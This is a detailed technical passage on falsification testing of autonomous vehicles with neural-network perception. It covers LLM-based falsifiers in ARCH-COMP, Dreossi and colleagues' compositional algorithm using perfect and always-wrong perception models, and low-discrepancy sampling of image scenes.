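The tests ran LLM-Falsifier with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 requirements from ARCH-COMP 2025. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked the tools by the number of successful searches and then by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, counting two ties with FReaK. On six requirements, including the speed limit of 120, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in all ten searches. A numerical method has no scores to learn from before its first simulation, so it could do this only by luck.

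Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, to test which information mattered, adding it to the prompt one piece at a time. For three of the requirements, the table shows the number of successful searches out of ten, then the average number of simulations in those searches. The second requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 50 for the first eight. The third is a nested condition on the gaps between five cars in a line.

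| Contents of the prompt | Speed limit of 120 | Speed limit at low engine speed | Gaps between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and scores only | 9; 25.2 | 5; 60.2 | 10; 12.0 |
| Plus formula and names | 10; 1.4 | 9; 50.7 | 5; 59.0 |
| Plus output values | 10; 1.4 | 10; 14.2 | 4; 49.5 |
| Plus critical time | 10; 1.2 | 10; 9.3 | 7; 29.0 |

For the plain speed limit, the names account for nearly all of the improvement. The second requirement is harder to falsify because the car has to go fast while its engine turns slowly, and the output values help most there. On the third, the extra information made the small model worse. Even gpt-5-mini with the full prompt took 17.1 simulations on average, more than the small model took with numbers alone.

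The 14 first places should be interpreted cautiously. The transmission benchmark has been public since the mid-2010s, so it may have been in the models' training data, and removing the names would also remove the cue for recalling it. The advantage can also disappear when the names don't suggest an obvious strategy. On a requirement for a controller that levitates a magnet, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one search out of ten, after 97 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after about 39 on average. LLM-Falsifier found no failing run for four requirements, although its limit of 100 simulations per search, against 1,500 for the other tools, may explain some of these failures. It is also slow, at about 82 seconds per step on the transmission car, so it is most useful when each simulation takes a long time.

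Another tool that uses a language model, GLLMPro, entered the 2026 competition and broke the speed limit of 120 with the first simulation in each of its ten searches. This makes the result on this requirement seem reliable. But on the third requirement in the table above, the newcomer CRLFal needed only 4.5 simulations on average, so LLM-Falsifier, which ranked first there in 2025, may no longer lead.

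None of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks in 2025 or 2026 contains a camera or any other image-based perception. Some contain neural networks, but these control a magnet or a steam condenser, or are artificial systems that a program trained to serve as new test problems. The competition is a good guide to searching over pedal inputs and speeds, but it offers no direct evidence about searching over a car's visual inputs.

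### When the score gives no direction

The braking car illustrates how a perception network makes the search harder. The car again starts at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, and the falsifier varies only the brightness of the scene. As the scene darkens, the robustness stays at +6.7 until the network stops reporting the obstacle, then drops at once to −13.3. A scene just bright enough for the network gets the same score as one in full daylight, so the scores don't show whether darkening or brightening the scene would bring it closer to a failure.

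Each of the search methods loses its advantage on such a plateau. In simulated annealing, Δ is zero, so the search accepts every move and becomes a random walk. CMA-ES has no basis for choosing which inputs to keep. Bayesian optimisation fits a flat model, which predicts with increasing confidence that the scenes between its samples are safe too. If the network fails in the darkest 2% of the brightness range, random sampling needs about 50 simulations on average to find a failure, and the guided methods are unlikely to do much better. If the failure also requires the obstacle to be in a particular tenth of the sideways positions, the average rises to 500.

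The gear requirements in ARCH-COMP have the same problem, although they involve no camera. A gear is a whole number, so the robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5. LLM-Falsifier found no counterexamples for four requirements, two of which are gear requirements. GLLMPro falsified both using step-shaped inputs, but it took 36 and 161 simulations on average, compared with 21 and 48 for random sampling. FReaK needed fewer than ten for each in the 2025 round, under the freer input rules, perhaps because it models how the car's signals evolve and not just the final score. For the braking car, though, a model of the car's motion would not help find the brightness at which the network fails.

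How flat the score is depends on how the network fails. If darkness only delays the first detection, the score falls as the scene gets darker. The car needs 43.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, so a first detection at a distance D between 30 m and 50 m gives a robustness of D − 43.3. Detection at 46 m would give +2.7 and detection at 42 m would give −1.3, so a falsifier could follow the falling score towards darker scenes. The plateau appears when the network recognises the obstacle in all the images of an approach or in none of them, which is plausible because the images are so alike.

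A tester who can see the network's confidence could add it to the score, since confidence might start to fall before the answer changes. But confidence is not a dependable guide, because, as Dreossi and colleagues note, a small change to an image can make even a well-trained network choose the wrong label with great confidence. A language model might do well here by guessing that cameras work poorly in the dark. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not test this, and such a guess would lead to failures an engineer already expects rather than strange ones.

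### Crashes that no camera could prevent

Speed and distance have the opposite problem, because they have a clear effect on robustness that steers the search in the wrong direction. From the same start of 20 m/s and 50 m, adding 1 m/s lowers the robustness by 3.9 even if the camera works perfectly, and starting a metre closer lowers it by 1. A falsifier that follows these decreases in robustness raises the speed and shortens the gap until the car crashes.

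If the search covers speeds from 10 to 25 m/s and distances from 30 to 60 m, it will tend towards a run at 25 m/s from 30 m. The car needs 64.6 m to stop, so the robustness is −34.6, the lowest in these ranges. This run is a genuine counterexample to G(d > 0), but it is useless for judging the camera because both sensors detect the obstacle immediately.

Such crashes are also common, because the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance in about 31% of these starting conditions. Even random sampling would find one in about three simulations on average, so we would usually learn nothing about the network from a falsifier that stops at its first counterexample. Letting it continue would mostly produce more crashes of the same kind.

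For the example car, the stopping-distance formula is enough to exclude these starts. A detailed simulator, with tyres, gears and a brake system that takes time to build up pressure, rarely has such a formula. The tester then has to simulate a car whose camera never makes a mistake to find which starts to exclude.

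## Using perfect and always-wrong perception to find where errors matter

Before testing the network on pictures, Dreossi and colleagues simulate two simplified cars, one with a camera that is always right and one with a camera that is always wrong. If the first car crashes, no camera could have prevented the crash, and if the second stops in time, the camera's output makes no difference. The starting conditions worth investigating are those from which the first car stops and the second crashes.

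### Algorithm 1, line by line

The 2019 article presents the procedure as Algorithm 1, which takes a model M of the whole system and an STL requirement φ. Line 1 only names the function and these inputs. A model's validity domain is the set of inputs for which it satisfies the requirement. In the table, U⁺ is the validity domain of the perfect-perception model, M⁺, and U⁻ is that of the always-wrong model, M⁻.

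| Line | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Separate the network from M and put perfect answers in its place | M⁺ |
| 3 | Sort the inputs by whether M⁺ satisfies φ | U⁺, and the inputs that fail even with perfect perception |
| 4 | Put wrong answers in the network's place | M⁻ |
| 5 | Sort the inputs by whether M⁻ satisfies φ | U⁻, and the inputs that fail with wrong answers |
| 6 | Remove U⁻ from U⁺ | the region of uncertainty |
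| 7 | Search the region for images the network misreads | a small set of suspect inputs |
| 8 | Run a falsifier on M, using only the suspect inputs | counterexamples |
| 9 | Return the failures from lines 3 and 8 | the final list |

Lines 2 and 4 require no training. The simulator has the obstacle's true position, so the tester can replace the network with a rule that returns the true label or one that returns the opposite. Neither rule needs the simulator to draw images, so for the braking car, the tester varies only the starting speed and distance.

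Lines 3 and 5 work by sampling. The falsifier Breach simulates the simplified model from many starting points and records whether each run satisfies φ, since these lines don't need the robustness.

Line 7 calls a second program, the ML analyser, which tests the network on pictures without simulating the car. A picture shows how far away the obstacle is but not how fast the car is going, so the region is first converted to a range of distances. The ML analyser generates pictures of obstacles in that range and looks for ones the network misreads, as the next section explains. It returns the distances for those pictures, along with details such as brightness.

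Line 8 needs complete starts, so the speeds must be added back. If the network misreads a picture of an obstacle at 35 m, the suspect inputs are all the starts in the region with that picture's distance, brightness and sideways position, whatever their speed. The falsifier then simulates the full system, including the real network, from some of these starts.

### The region for the braking car

With a perfect camera, the braking car avoids a crash if its stopping distance is less than its starting distance d₀. With an always-wrong camera, it has to stop within the radar's 30 m. For starts at 30 m or more, the region of uncertainty is therefore

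30 ≤ v²/12 + 0.5v < d₀

Solving v²/12 + 0.5v = D for the speed gives v = −3 + √(9 + 12D), which is 16.2 m/s for D = 30 and 21.7 m/s for D = 50. Starting from 50 m, the car is safe on radar alone up to 16.2 m/s, and above 21.7 m/s it crashes even with perfect perception, so the network's output affects whether it crashes only between these speeds.

The next table gives the robustness of G(d > 0) for several speeds and a starting distance of 50 m. The last column gives the number of images in a row that the network has to miss before a crash becomes unavoidable, assuming ten images a second with the first at the start of the run.

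| Speed (m/s) | Robustness, perfect camera | Robustness, always-wrong camera | Misses in a row that cause a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | +23.8 | +3.8 | none: the radar is enough |
| 17 | +17.4 | −2.6 | 11 |
| 19 | +10.4 | −9.6 | 6 |
| 20 | +6.7 | −13.3 | 4 |
| 21 | +2.8 | −17.3 | 2 |
| 22 | −1.3 | −21.3 | none: the car crashes anyway |

Starts within the region differ widely in how long the network has to fail. At 17 m/s it has to fail for a full second, while at 21 m/s two bad images are enough. Algorithm 1 treats both starts alike, but a tester with little time would do well to begin near the region's upper edge.

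In the previous section's ranges of speed and distance, about 31% of starting conditions end in a crash even with a perfect camera. Another 41.4% are safe on radar alone, so camera errors matter only in the remaining 27.4%. Limiting the search to that region helps, but most of the saving comes from testing pictures without driving the car.

Suppose, as before, that the network misses the obstacle only in the darkest 2% of scenes, and then only in a tenth of the sideways positions. A random search of the whole loop would need about 1,800 simulations on average to find a crash that the camera caused. It would also produce about 570 crashes that no camera could prevent, and someone would have to tell the two kinds apart. With the split, the ML analyser needs about 500 pictures on average to find a scene the network misreads, and a single full simulation can then confirm the crash.

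Computing the two validity domains on a grid of 16 speeds and 16 distances takes 512 simulations, 256 for each model, though these are quick because they contain no images. The domains don't depend on the network, so the tester can reuse them for every later version. But the grid grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 16 values for each of six inputs, it would require about 17 million simulations per model.

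### When a misread scene does no harm

Many of the suspect inputs will turn out to be harmless in line 8 of Algorithm 1. The algorithm covers only one round, and *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), from the same research group, describes the rounds that should follow. If a misread scene cannot be extended to a failure of the whole system, the falsifier updates the region and passes it back to the ML analyser. The two programs repeat this exchange until they determine whether the system meets the requirement or time runs out. Neither article gives a rule for updating the region.

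Deleting every start that turned out to be safe can discard real failures. Suppose the car starts at 18 m/s from 50 m, and the ML analyser has found a dim scene in which the network misses the obstacle at 50 m. In the full simulation, the network detects the obstacle at 45 m, and the car, which needs 36 m to stop, stops with 9 m to spare. In a slightly darker scene, the network might miss the obstacle until the car is within 36 m and can no longer stop in time. Deleting the start would remove this darker scene from the search too.

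A better update would keep the start and set a stricter condition on the scene. The falsifier can determine that a failure matters only if it lasts from 50 m to 36 m, which is eight images in a row. The ML analyser can then look for scenes that the network misreads at all eight distances. Dreossi and colleagues mention this kind of closer cooperation, in which each program's results guide the other's sampling, as future work.

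Such an update matters more when the system remembers what it has seen. In the example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracking program keeps a detected car in memory until the network has missed it nine times in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash. Up to 13 misread pictures of the stopped car in a row are harmless there, so an ML analyser that returned single pictures would keep sending back scenes that don't cause a crash.

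### What a reported failure means

A counterexample from line 8 comes from running the full simulator with the real network, so mistakes in M⁺ or M⁻ cannot produce a false one. They can still waste time or cause the search to miss a failure.

The region also helps to explain a crash. Each suspect start is safe with perfect perception, so if the car crashes from it, correct answers from the network would have prevented the crash. This is stronger evidence that perception errors caused the crash than a violation of requirement R4, which shows only that a crash followed a perception failure.

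Line 9 also returns the inputs that failed in line 3, which Algorithm 1 never runs on the full system. Most will be real failures, but a perception error can occasionally prevent a crash. Suppose a bend hides the obstacle until it is 40 m away and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. With perfect perception the car crashes, since it needs 43.3 m to stop. If the real network mistakes a road sign for an obstacle when the car is still 60 m from the real one, the car brakes early and stops 16.7 m short of it. It is therefore worth simulating the line 3 failures on the full system before calling them counterexamples.

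### When always wrong is not the worst case

The region is useful only if it contains the failures. For the braking car, it contains every crash that the camera can cause. The brakes stay on after the first detection, so only the timing of that detection matters. An always-wrong camera delays it as long as possible, so no other pattern of outputs can be worse.

This argument depends on the details of the car. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* says only that U⁺ "is expected" to contain U⁻, and a small change to the example can reverse this relationship.

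Suppose the car starts 100 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and its camera can see the obstacle only from 60 m. An always-wrong camera reports an obstacle on the clear road, so the car brakes at once and stops 56.7 m short. With perfect perception, it brakes at 60 m and stops 16.7 m short. The car is safe in both cases, so this start is not in the region. But if a network classifies the clear road correctly and then misses the obstacle, the car has only its radar to rely on and ends up 13.3 m past the obstacle.

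The region is empty at every speed, because the always-wrong car is safe up to 31.8 m/s and the perfect one only up to 24 m/s. The ML analyser would have no scenes to search, and a tester might conclude that the camera doesn't matter. The problem did not arise in the published braking model, where the vehicle ahead is in the scene from the start. An easy fix is to match the pessimistic camera to the requirement. It should never report an obstacle if the requirement is about collisions, and always report one if the requirement is about needless braking.

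Flickering answers are harder to deal with. Suppose the car brakes only after tracking the same object for half a second, and its software starts a new track and a new wait whenever the camera's label for the object changes. The car approaches the object at 15 m/s from 50 m away and needs 26.25 m to stop, including the distance it travels during one half-second wait.

| Camera | Last new track begins at | Robustness |
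|---|---|---|
| Always reports the obstacle | 50 m | +23.8 |
| Never reports the obstacle | 30 m, from the radar | +3.8 |
| Reports the obstacle only between 24 m and 18 m | 18 m | −8.3 |

In the third case, the radar begins a track at 30 m. The camera detects the obstacle 0.4 seconds later, which starts a second track, and loses it after another 0.4 seconds, which starts a third. The brakes engage 10.5 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 10 m/s (36 km/h). The car would have avoided the collision if the camera had been wrong throughout. Because the start is safe for both simplified cars, it lies outside the region and Algorithm 1 would never examine it.

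The software in the Tempe crash had a similar rule. According to the NTSB, it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the impact, the label for the woman pushing her bicycle alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other", and after each change the software predicted that she would stay where she was. Keeping the wrong label "vehicle" might not have saved her, because whenever that label persisted, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Uber's test division, which ran the car, has since changed the software to keep the history.

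*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured the effect of such a reset in a motorway simulation. The vehicle ahead vanished from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and the controller treated it as a new object when it returned. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. This is evidence that resets cause crashes, but it doesn't show that losing a vehicle intermittently is worse than never detecting it. A vehicle that never reappeared would presumably have been more dangerous still, though which error is worse in general depends on the controller.

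### Errors at the edges of the region

Sampling can also put the edges of the region in the wrong place. Suppose the tester simulates only whole-number speeds for starts at 50 m. The car with always-wrong perception is safe at 16 m/s and crashes at 17, while the car with perfect perception is safe at 21 and crashes at 22. If the tester assigns every other speed the result of the nearest simulated speed, the estimated region runs from 16.5 to 21.5 m/s, but the true region runs from 16.2 to 21.7.

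The missing strip at the top of the region is narrow, but it is where a single missed image causes a crash. A cautious tester would extend the region to the nearest samples outside it, here 16 and 22 m/s, and accept some wasted work.

Wrongly marking a start as safe is a worse error for the always-wrong car than for the perfect car. If the tester makes this error for the always-wrong car, it drops the start from the region and misses any failure there. With the perfect car, the start stays in the region, so the tester does some extra searching and may wrongly attribute a crash to the network.

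If the always-wrong car crashes in an isolated region containing 1% of the starts, 256 random samples have about an 8% chance of missing it. One could try to rule out such regions by assuming that driving slower or starting farther away never makes the car less safe. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, use assumptions like these to speed up the analysis of an emergency braking system, but they also construct cases where the assumptions fail.

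In one case, a car is 20 m from an obstacle, and its detector checks once a second and sees the obstacle half the time. When the car detects the obstacle, it brakes at 10 m/s² if the obstacle is within 11 m and at 3 m/s² if it is farther away. The chance of stopping in time is 50% from 9 m/s but only 34% from 8 m/s. This is because after one second without braking, the faster car is exactly 11 m away and can brake at 10 m/s², while the slower car is still 12 m away and can brake only at 3 m/s². In the experiments, the assumptions held in most states, and the resulting estimates did not overstate safety. The estimates are therefore a reasonable way to fill in the gaps between samples, provided that the tester samples more densely wherever the controller switches modes.

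### Distances, boxes and other outputs

Many perception networks return a distance, a speed or a bounding box (a rectangle around each object in the image) rather than a yes-or-no label, so their output can be wrong in countless ways instead of just one.

Suppose the network estimates the distance to the obstacle, and the car, travelling at 20 m/s, begins braking half a second after the estimate falls to 50 m. If the estimate is 20 m too low, it reaches 50 m when the car is 70 m away, and the car stops 26.7 m short of the obstacle. If the estimate is 5 m too high, it reaches 50 m when the car is 45 m away, and the car stops 1.7 m short. If it is 20 m too high, it reaches 50 m when the car is only 30 m away, and the car crashes. All three networks are always wrong, but this starting condition belongs in the region where errors matter only if "always wrong" means an error like the third network's.

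*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle, sorts the errors by their effect. It treats an object that is closer than the network reports like a missed object, because the car mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one. It treats an object that is farther away than reported like a false alarm. This works for braking, where an error in one direction is clearly more dangerous. In steering, an error to the left may be dangerous on one bend and harmless on the next, so no constant error is the worst throughout a drive.

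Finding how large an error the car can tolerate is more informative. In the example, the robustness is 6.7 m minus the overestimate until the radar takes over at 30 m, so the car is safe as long as the overestimate is less than 6.7 m. The ML analyser can then search for scenes in which the network overestimates the distance by at least 6.7 m, instead of searching for "wrong" distances.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) develops this idea formally. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, where ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that component M has property P if its surroundings satisfy assumption A. Here M would be the car without its network, P the requirement that the car doesn't crash, and A a condition on the network's estimates. The method generates A, so nobody has to decide in advance which estimates count as wrong.

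### Replacing the always-wrong model

The simplest remedy is to leave out lines 4 to 6. Dreossi and colleagues note that the method also works without M⁻, using all of U⁺ as the region. For the braking car, the region then grows from 27.4% of the starts to 68.8%, about two and a half times as much to search. But it includes both failures that the always-wrong model missed, one with the phantom obstacle and one with the flickering label. When each simulation takes little compute, this seems the better default unless the tester can show, as for the original braking car, that constant errors are the worst ones.

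A more precise remedy is to replace M⁻ with a model whose camera may give any sequence of answers, and to exclude a starting condition from the region only if the car is safe for every sequence. Apart from sampling error, the region then contains every starting condition from which the network causes a crash, because the network's real answers are one of those sequences.

Testing every sequence is difficult because there are so many. An approach at 15 m/s from 50 m takes about 3.3 seconds, or 34 images. These allow 2³⁴ sequences of yes-or-no answers, or about 17 billion. Only 1,124 of them change at most twice, including the flickering camera's sequence above. A tester could simulate all 1,124 from each start, or let a falsifier choose when the answer changes, as it chooses control points for a throttle.

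Limiting the number of changes requires a judgement about which errors are plausible. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on building safety arguments for perception, expresses such judgements as misperception patterns. A misperception pattern is a set of drives that all contain certain errors, for example drives in which the network misses a vehicle within 20 m. Engineers could replace the single always-wrong model with each of the patterns they consider dangerous, but the resulting region could miss situations where only errors outside those patterns matter.

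For numerical outputs, a set of possible estimates at each moment replaces "any sequence". *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) replaces the camera and network with a function that returns such a set, for example every distance within 3 m of the true one. If the set always contains the network's real answer, the runs of the simplified system include every run of the real one. Widening the set makes it less likely to leave out some of the network's errors, but it may then include errors so large that hardly any starting state is safe.

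All of these models treat an error as either possible or impossible. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) instead calculates how much each error in each state adds to the risk of failure, using a rough statistical model of the errors the network tends to make. For the braking car at 20 m/s, missing the obstacle at 50 m adds little risk, because the network has three more chances to detect it. Missing it at 44 m, after three earlier misses, makes a crash certain. An ML analyser could use this information to start with scenes where the obstacle is around 44 m away.

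The statistical model can also be built from test data in a way that allows for their uncertainty. If a network detects the obstacle in 95 of 100 pictures taken at similar distances, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate the chance of a crash using the least favourable rates in such intervals. They also correct for changes in the detection rate within each range of distances. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting model does not overstate the car's safety. In their braking tests, one of which used the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, the model did not overstate safety, while simpler models sometimes did.

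## Searching for scenes that the perception network misreads

In the braking example, the region of uncertainty covers distances from 30 to 60 m, so the ML analyser has to find pictures of obstacles in this range that the network misreads. Since it can't try every picture, it needs a small set of numbers to search over.

### Three numbers instead of 1.8 million

Dreossi and colleagues search over pictures of one car on a two-lane desert road. They vary three scene parameters (the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness) rather than the 1.8 million colour values in a picture. Each parameter runs from 0 to 1, so every scene is a point in a cube. At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left and close to the camera in a dark picture, and at (1, 1, 1) it is on the right and far away in a bright one.

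The concretisation function γ maps each point in the cube to a picture, and the abstraction function α maps a picture back to its point. For the scene at point a, the network f outputs f(γ(a)), which depends only on a's three coordinates. Dreossi and colleagues require that α never map two different pictures to the same point. This is possible only because the cube covers a narrow set of pictures, which excludes, for example, a lorry in a tunnel.

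The distance axis links each picture to a state of the vehicle. In the published examples, a depth of 0.2 corresponds to 40 m and a depth of 0.28 to 56 m, so the whole axis covers 200 m. Dreossi and colleagues set this scale by hand. For the braking car, the analyser can search only depths from 0.15 to 0.30 and convert the depth of any misread picture into a starting distance for the falsifier.

The picture generator and the vehicle simulator must use the same definition of distance. If one measures between the centres of two cars and the other between their bumpers, their values will differ by about 4.5 m for ordinary cars. From an initial speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 50 m, the braking car stops with only 6.7 m to spare, so this mismatch would use up most of the margin.

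Because the generator put the car in the picture, it can also supply the correct label, "obstacle", and nobody has to label the picture by hand. Good labelled data is otherwise expensive and laborious to collect, as Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. But the label can be unfair to the network, since a car in total darkness or behind a lorry still counts as an obstacle even if no human could see it in the picture. Missing that car may be just as dangerous, but the remedy is then a better sensor rather than a better network. Some simulators help to identify such cases, including the one described in *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports how much of each object is hidden, along with its outline and distance.

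### Making the pictures

The simplest generator edits a photograph. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) pastes a car onto a road background and shrinks it towards the vanishing point as its distance grows. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds fog, darkness, rain or snow to real road photographs without moving the cars. Its fog lets through a fraction e^(−0.06sd) of the light from an object d metres away, where s is the fog's intensity from 0 to 1. In the thickest fog, this is 30% at 20 m and 5% at 50 m. Edited photographs keep the texture of a real camera image, but the camera position is fixed, so they are less suited to showing an obstacle from every distance during an approach.

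A simulator can draw the scene from any position, but someone has to tell it where to put things. Twelve cars placed at random would face sideways or overlap. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduce a programming language for describing sensible scenes. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run of it draws one for the simulator to render. For example, this line places a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the camera and up to 10 m to either side:

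`Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)`

The car faces along the road by default, and the programmer can add conditions that every scene must meet. For the braking car, the ranges might be (-2, 2) and (30, 60).

After a failure, a tester can also write a Scenic program that reproduces the misread scene, then vary the car's colour or angle while holding everything else fixed, to find out which feature affects the error. Fremont and colleagues used this approach to trace a single error to a gap in a detector's training data.

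Later versions also describe how road users behave. In a short program from *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025), a car follows its lane until it comes within a randomly chosen distance of a stationary car, between 1 and 15 m, and then changes lane. According to *ScenicRules* (2026), the language works with several common driving simulators, including CARLA and MetaDrive. Language models can also write the programs, and *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares models of different sizes on this task.

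Learned image generators may produce more lifelike pictures, but they can also make the automatic labels wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, trained a generator on real weather scenes, used it to change the weather in driving images, and checked whether three driving networks behaved consistently across the versions. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, tried newer image editors, including GPT-Image-1, on rendered pictures of a car's interior. In preliminary trials, the editors sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera. If an editor moved an obstacle a few metres, the label would still be correct, but the picture would no longer match the starting distance. For the braking car, a simulator seems the safest choice, because one program can set the obstacle's position for both the picture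 and the drive.

All of these methods differ from adversarial noise, which changes pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Dimming a picture changes almost every pixel by a large amount, but a person can still easily recognize the car in it. Dim light also affects every image during an approach, so it could plausibly cause the long run of misses needed to make the braking car crash. Noise tuned to one image would have to work on the next one as well, after the obstacle has grown in the frame. An engineer who learns that the network fails in dim light also knows what to work on, which would be hard to learn from a list of altered pixel values.

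### Spreading the pictures evenly

If the analyser has time for a thousand pictures, it should spread them so that no large part of the cube goes untested. Discrepancy measures how far a set of m points falls short of this. For any box B inside the cube, compare the share of the points in the box with the share of the volume it takes up. The discrepancy is the largest difference over all possible boxes:

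D = max over B of | (number of points in B)/m − volume of B |

Strictly, this is a supremum, the smallest number that no box's value exceeds. A low-discrepancy sequence keeps D small no matter how many of its points the tester uses.

The Halton sequence is the standard example. Its i-th coordinate on each axis comes from writing i in a prime base, reversing the digits and putting them after the radix point, with a different prime for each axis. The table uses base 2 for the distance, scaled to cover 30 to 60 m, and base 3 for the brightness.

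| i | In base 2, reversed | In base 3, reversed | Distance | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 0.1 = 1/2 | 1 → 0.1 = 1/3 | 45.0 m | 0.33 |
| 2 | 10 → 0.01 = 1/4 | 2 → 0.2 = 2/3 | 37.5 m | 0.67 |
| 3 | 11 → 0.11 = 3/4 | 10 → 0.01 = 1/9 | 52.5 m | 0.11 |
| 4 | 100 → 0.001 = 1/8 | 11 → 0.11 = 4/9 | 33.8 m | 0.44 |
| 5 | 101 → 0.101 = 5/8 | 12 → 0.21 = 7/9 | 48.8 m | 0.78 |
| 6 | 110 → 0.011 = 3/8 | 20 → 0.02 = 2/9 | 41.3 m | 0.22 |

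Each new point lands in a gap left by the earlier ones. The box of scenes with brightness below 0.25 covers 25% of the area and contains two of the six points, or 33%, so the two shares differ by 0.08. Other boxes have larger differences, and the largest is the discrepancy.

A lattice sequence is even simpler. For m points in n dimensions, the i-th point is

(i/m, {iα₁}, …, {iαₙ₋₁})

where the α's are irrational numbers and the curly brackets mean "keep only the part after the decimal point". With m = 1,000, α₁ = √2 and α₂ = √3, the sequence starts with (0.001, 0.414, 0.732), (0.002, 0.828, 0.464) and (0.003, 0.243, 0.196). The first coordinate creeps from 0 to 1, so a tester who stops halfway has left half of that axis untested. With a Halton sequence it is safe to stop at any point.

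The earlier example of a rare failure shows the value of even spacing. The network misses the obstacle only when the scene is among the darkest 2% and the sideways position falls in one particular tenth of its range. The Halton search uses base 5 for the sideways position.

| Method | Pictures needed to find a misread scene |
|---|---|
| Random points | 500 on average, but more than 729 in 23% of searches |
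| Halton points | 27 to 729, depending on which tenth it is (324 on average) |
| Grid with ten levels per axis, at 0.05, 0.15, … 0.95 | all 1,000 pictures miss it |

The grid fails because its thousand pictures contain only ten levels of brightness, and none is dark enough. A grid that included brightness 0 would have succeeded, so the outcome depends on where the grid points fall relative to the failure. Halton points are only modestly better than random ones on average, but they avoid the unlucky searches in which random points miss the failure by chance. When Dreossi and colleagues tested a network that detects cows, a Halton sequence and a grid both found the same cluster of misread scenes, but only one of the two also found an isolated misread scene.

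### A map of the network's mistakes

A list of misread points doesn't show what lies between them. Algorithm 2 in the article by Dreossi and colleagues fills in the rest of the cube by building a map, f̃, that predicts the network's answer at any point:

1. Sample points from the cube, generate their pictures and record the network's answers.
2. Interpolate between these answers to get f̃.
3. Sample a fresh set of points and count how often f̃ disagrees with the network.
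4. If the share of disagreements is at most a chosen tolerance ε, return f̃. Otherwise, add more points to the first set and go back to step 2.

The loop is not guaranteed to end, although Dreossi and colleagues report that it always has in practice. The error in step 3 measures how closely the map matches the network, not how well the network recognises cars, so a network that never recognised a car would be easy to map with zero error.

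Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on two older image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. They sampled 1,000 lattice points from the desert-road cube and tested each map on 300 random points. The map disagreed with AlexNet on 26 of these points (an error of 0.0867) and with Inception-v3 on 52 (0.1733). Inception-v3 nevertheless recognised the car in more of the pictures. Perhaps its mistakes were more scattered and so harder to interpolate.

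AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane and to miss cars in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training may have included too few pictures of cars in the middle. Sampling at the lattice points also revealed a single scene that Inception-v3 misread, at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), surrounded by scenes it classified correctly. In the misread scene, the car is less than 5 m away and well to the left, in medium light.

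An interpolated map can easily miss such a scene. Suppose the network misreads a pocket of scenes filling a thousandth of the cube. If no sampled point falls in the pocket, the neighbouring answers are all correct, so the map shows the pocket as correct too. The check in step 3 is unlikely to reveal the problem, because 300 random test points all miss the pocket 74% of the time. Even if one lands in it, the measured error rises by only a third of a percentage point. A tester should therefore keep the list of misread points as well as the map.

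For the braking car, however, clusters are usually more dangerous than isolated points. As the car approaches the obstacle, the scene moves through the cube along the distance axis. If the car starts 50 m away at 18 m/s, it crashes only if the network misses the obstacle all the way down to 36 m. That stretch is a line of length 0.07 in the cube. An isolated misread scene might affect one image on that line, while a cluster stretched along the distance axis could affect all eight. The map shows such clusters well.

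### Letting earlier answers guide the search

Unlike Halton and lattice sampling, a guided search uses the network's earlier outputs to choose the next picture, much as a falsifier uses robustness. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues do this with Bayesian optimisation, which needs a numerical score from the network, not just "car" or "no car".

Li and colleagues use a Gaussian process to map the weather in which a detector is good enough. They tested three detectors, YOLO11s, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR-L, on 7,481 photographs edited to change the weather. They required an F1 score of at least 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed vehicles and false alarms. Fog, low light and rain each have nine levels, which gives 729 combinations, and testing a detector on one combination means running it on every photograph.

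The search picks the combination whose result should remove the most doubt about the others. In one search over fog and low light for YOLO11s, the eighth test was at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875, where the model predicted a 54% chance of passing. The detector scored 0.643 and failed. In the fifteenth test, at the same low light level but with fog at 0.375, it scored 0.668 and passed, so the boundary between passing and failing at that light level lies between fog 0.375 and 0.5.

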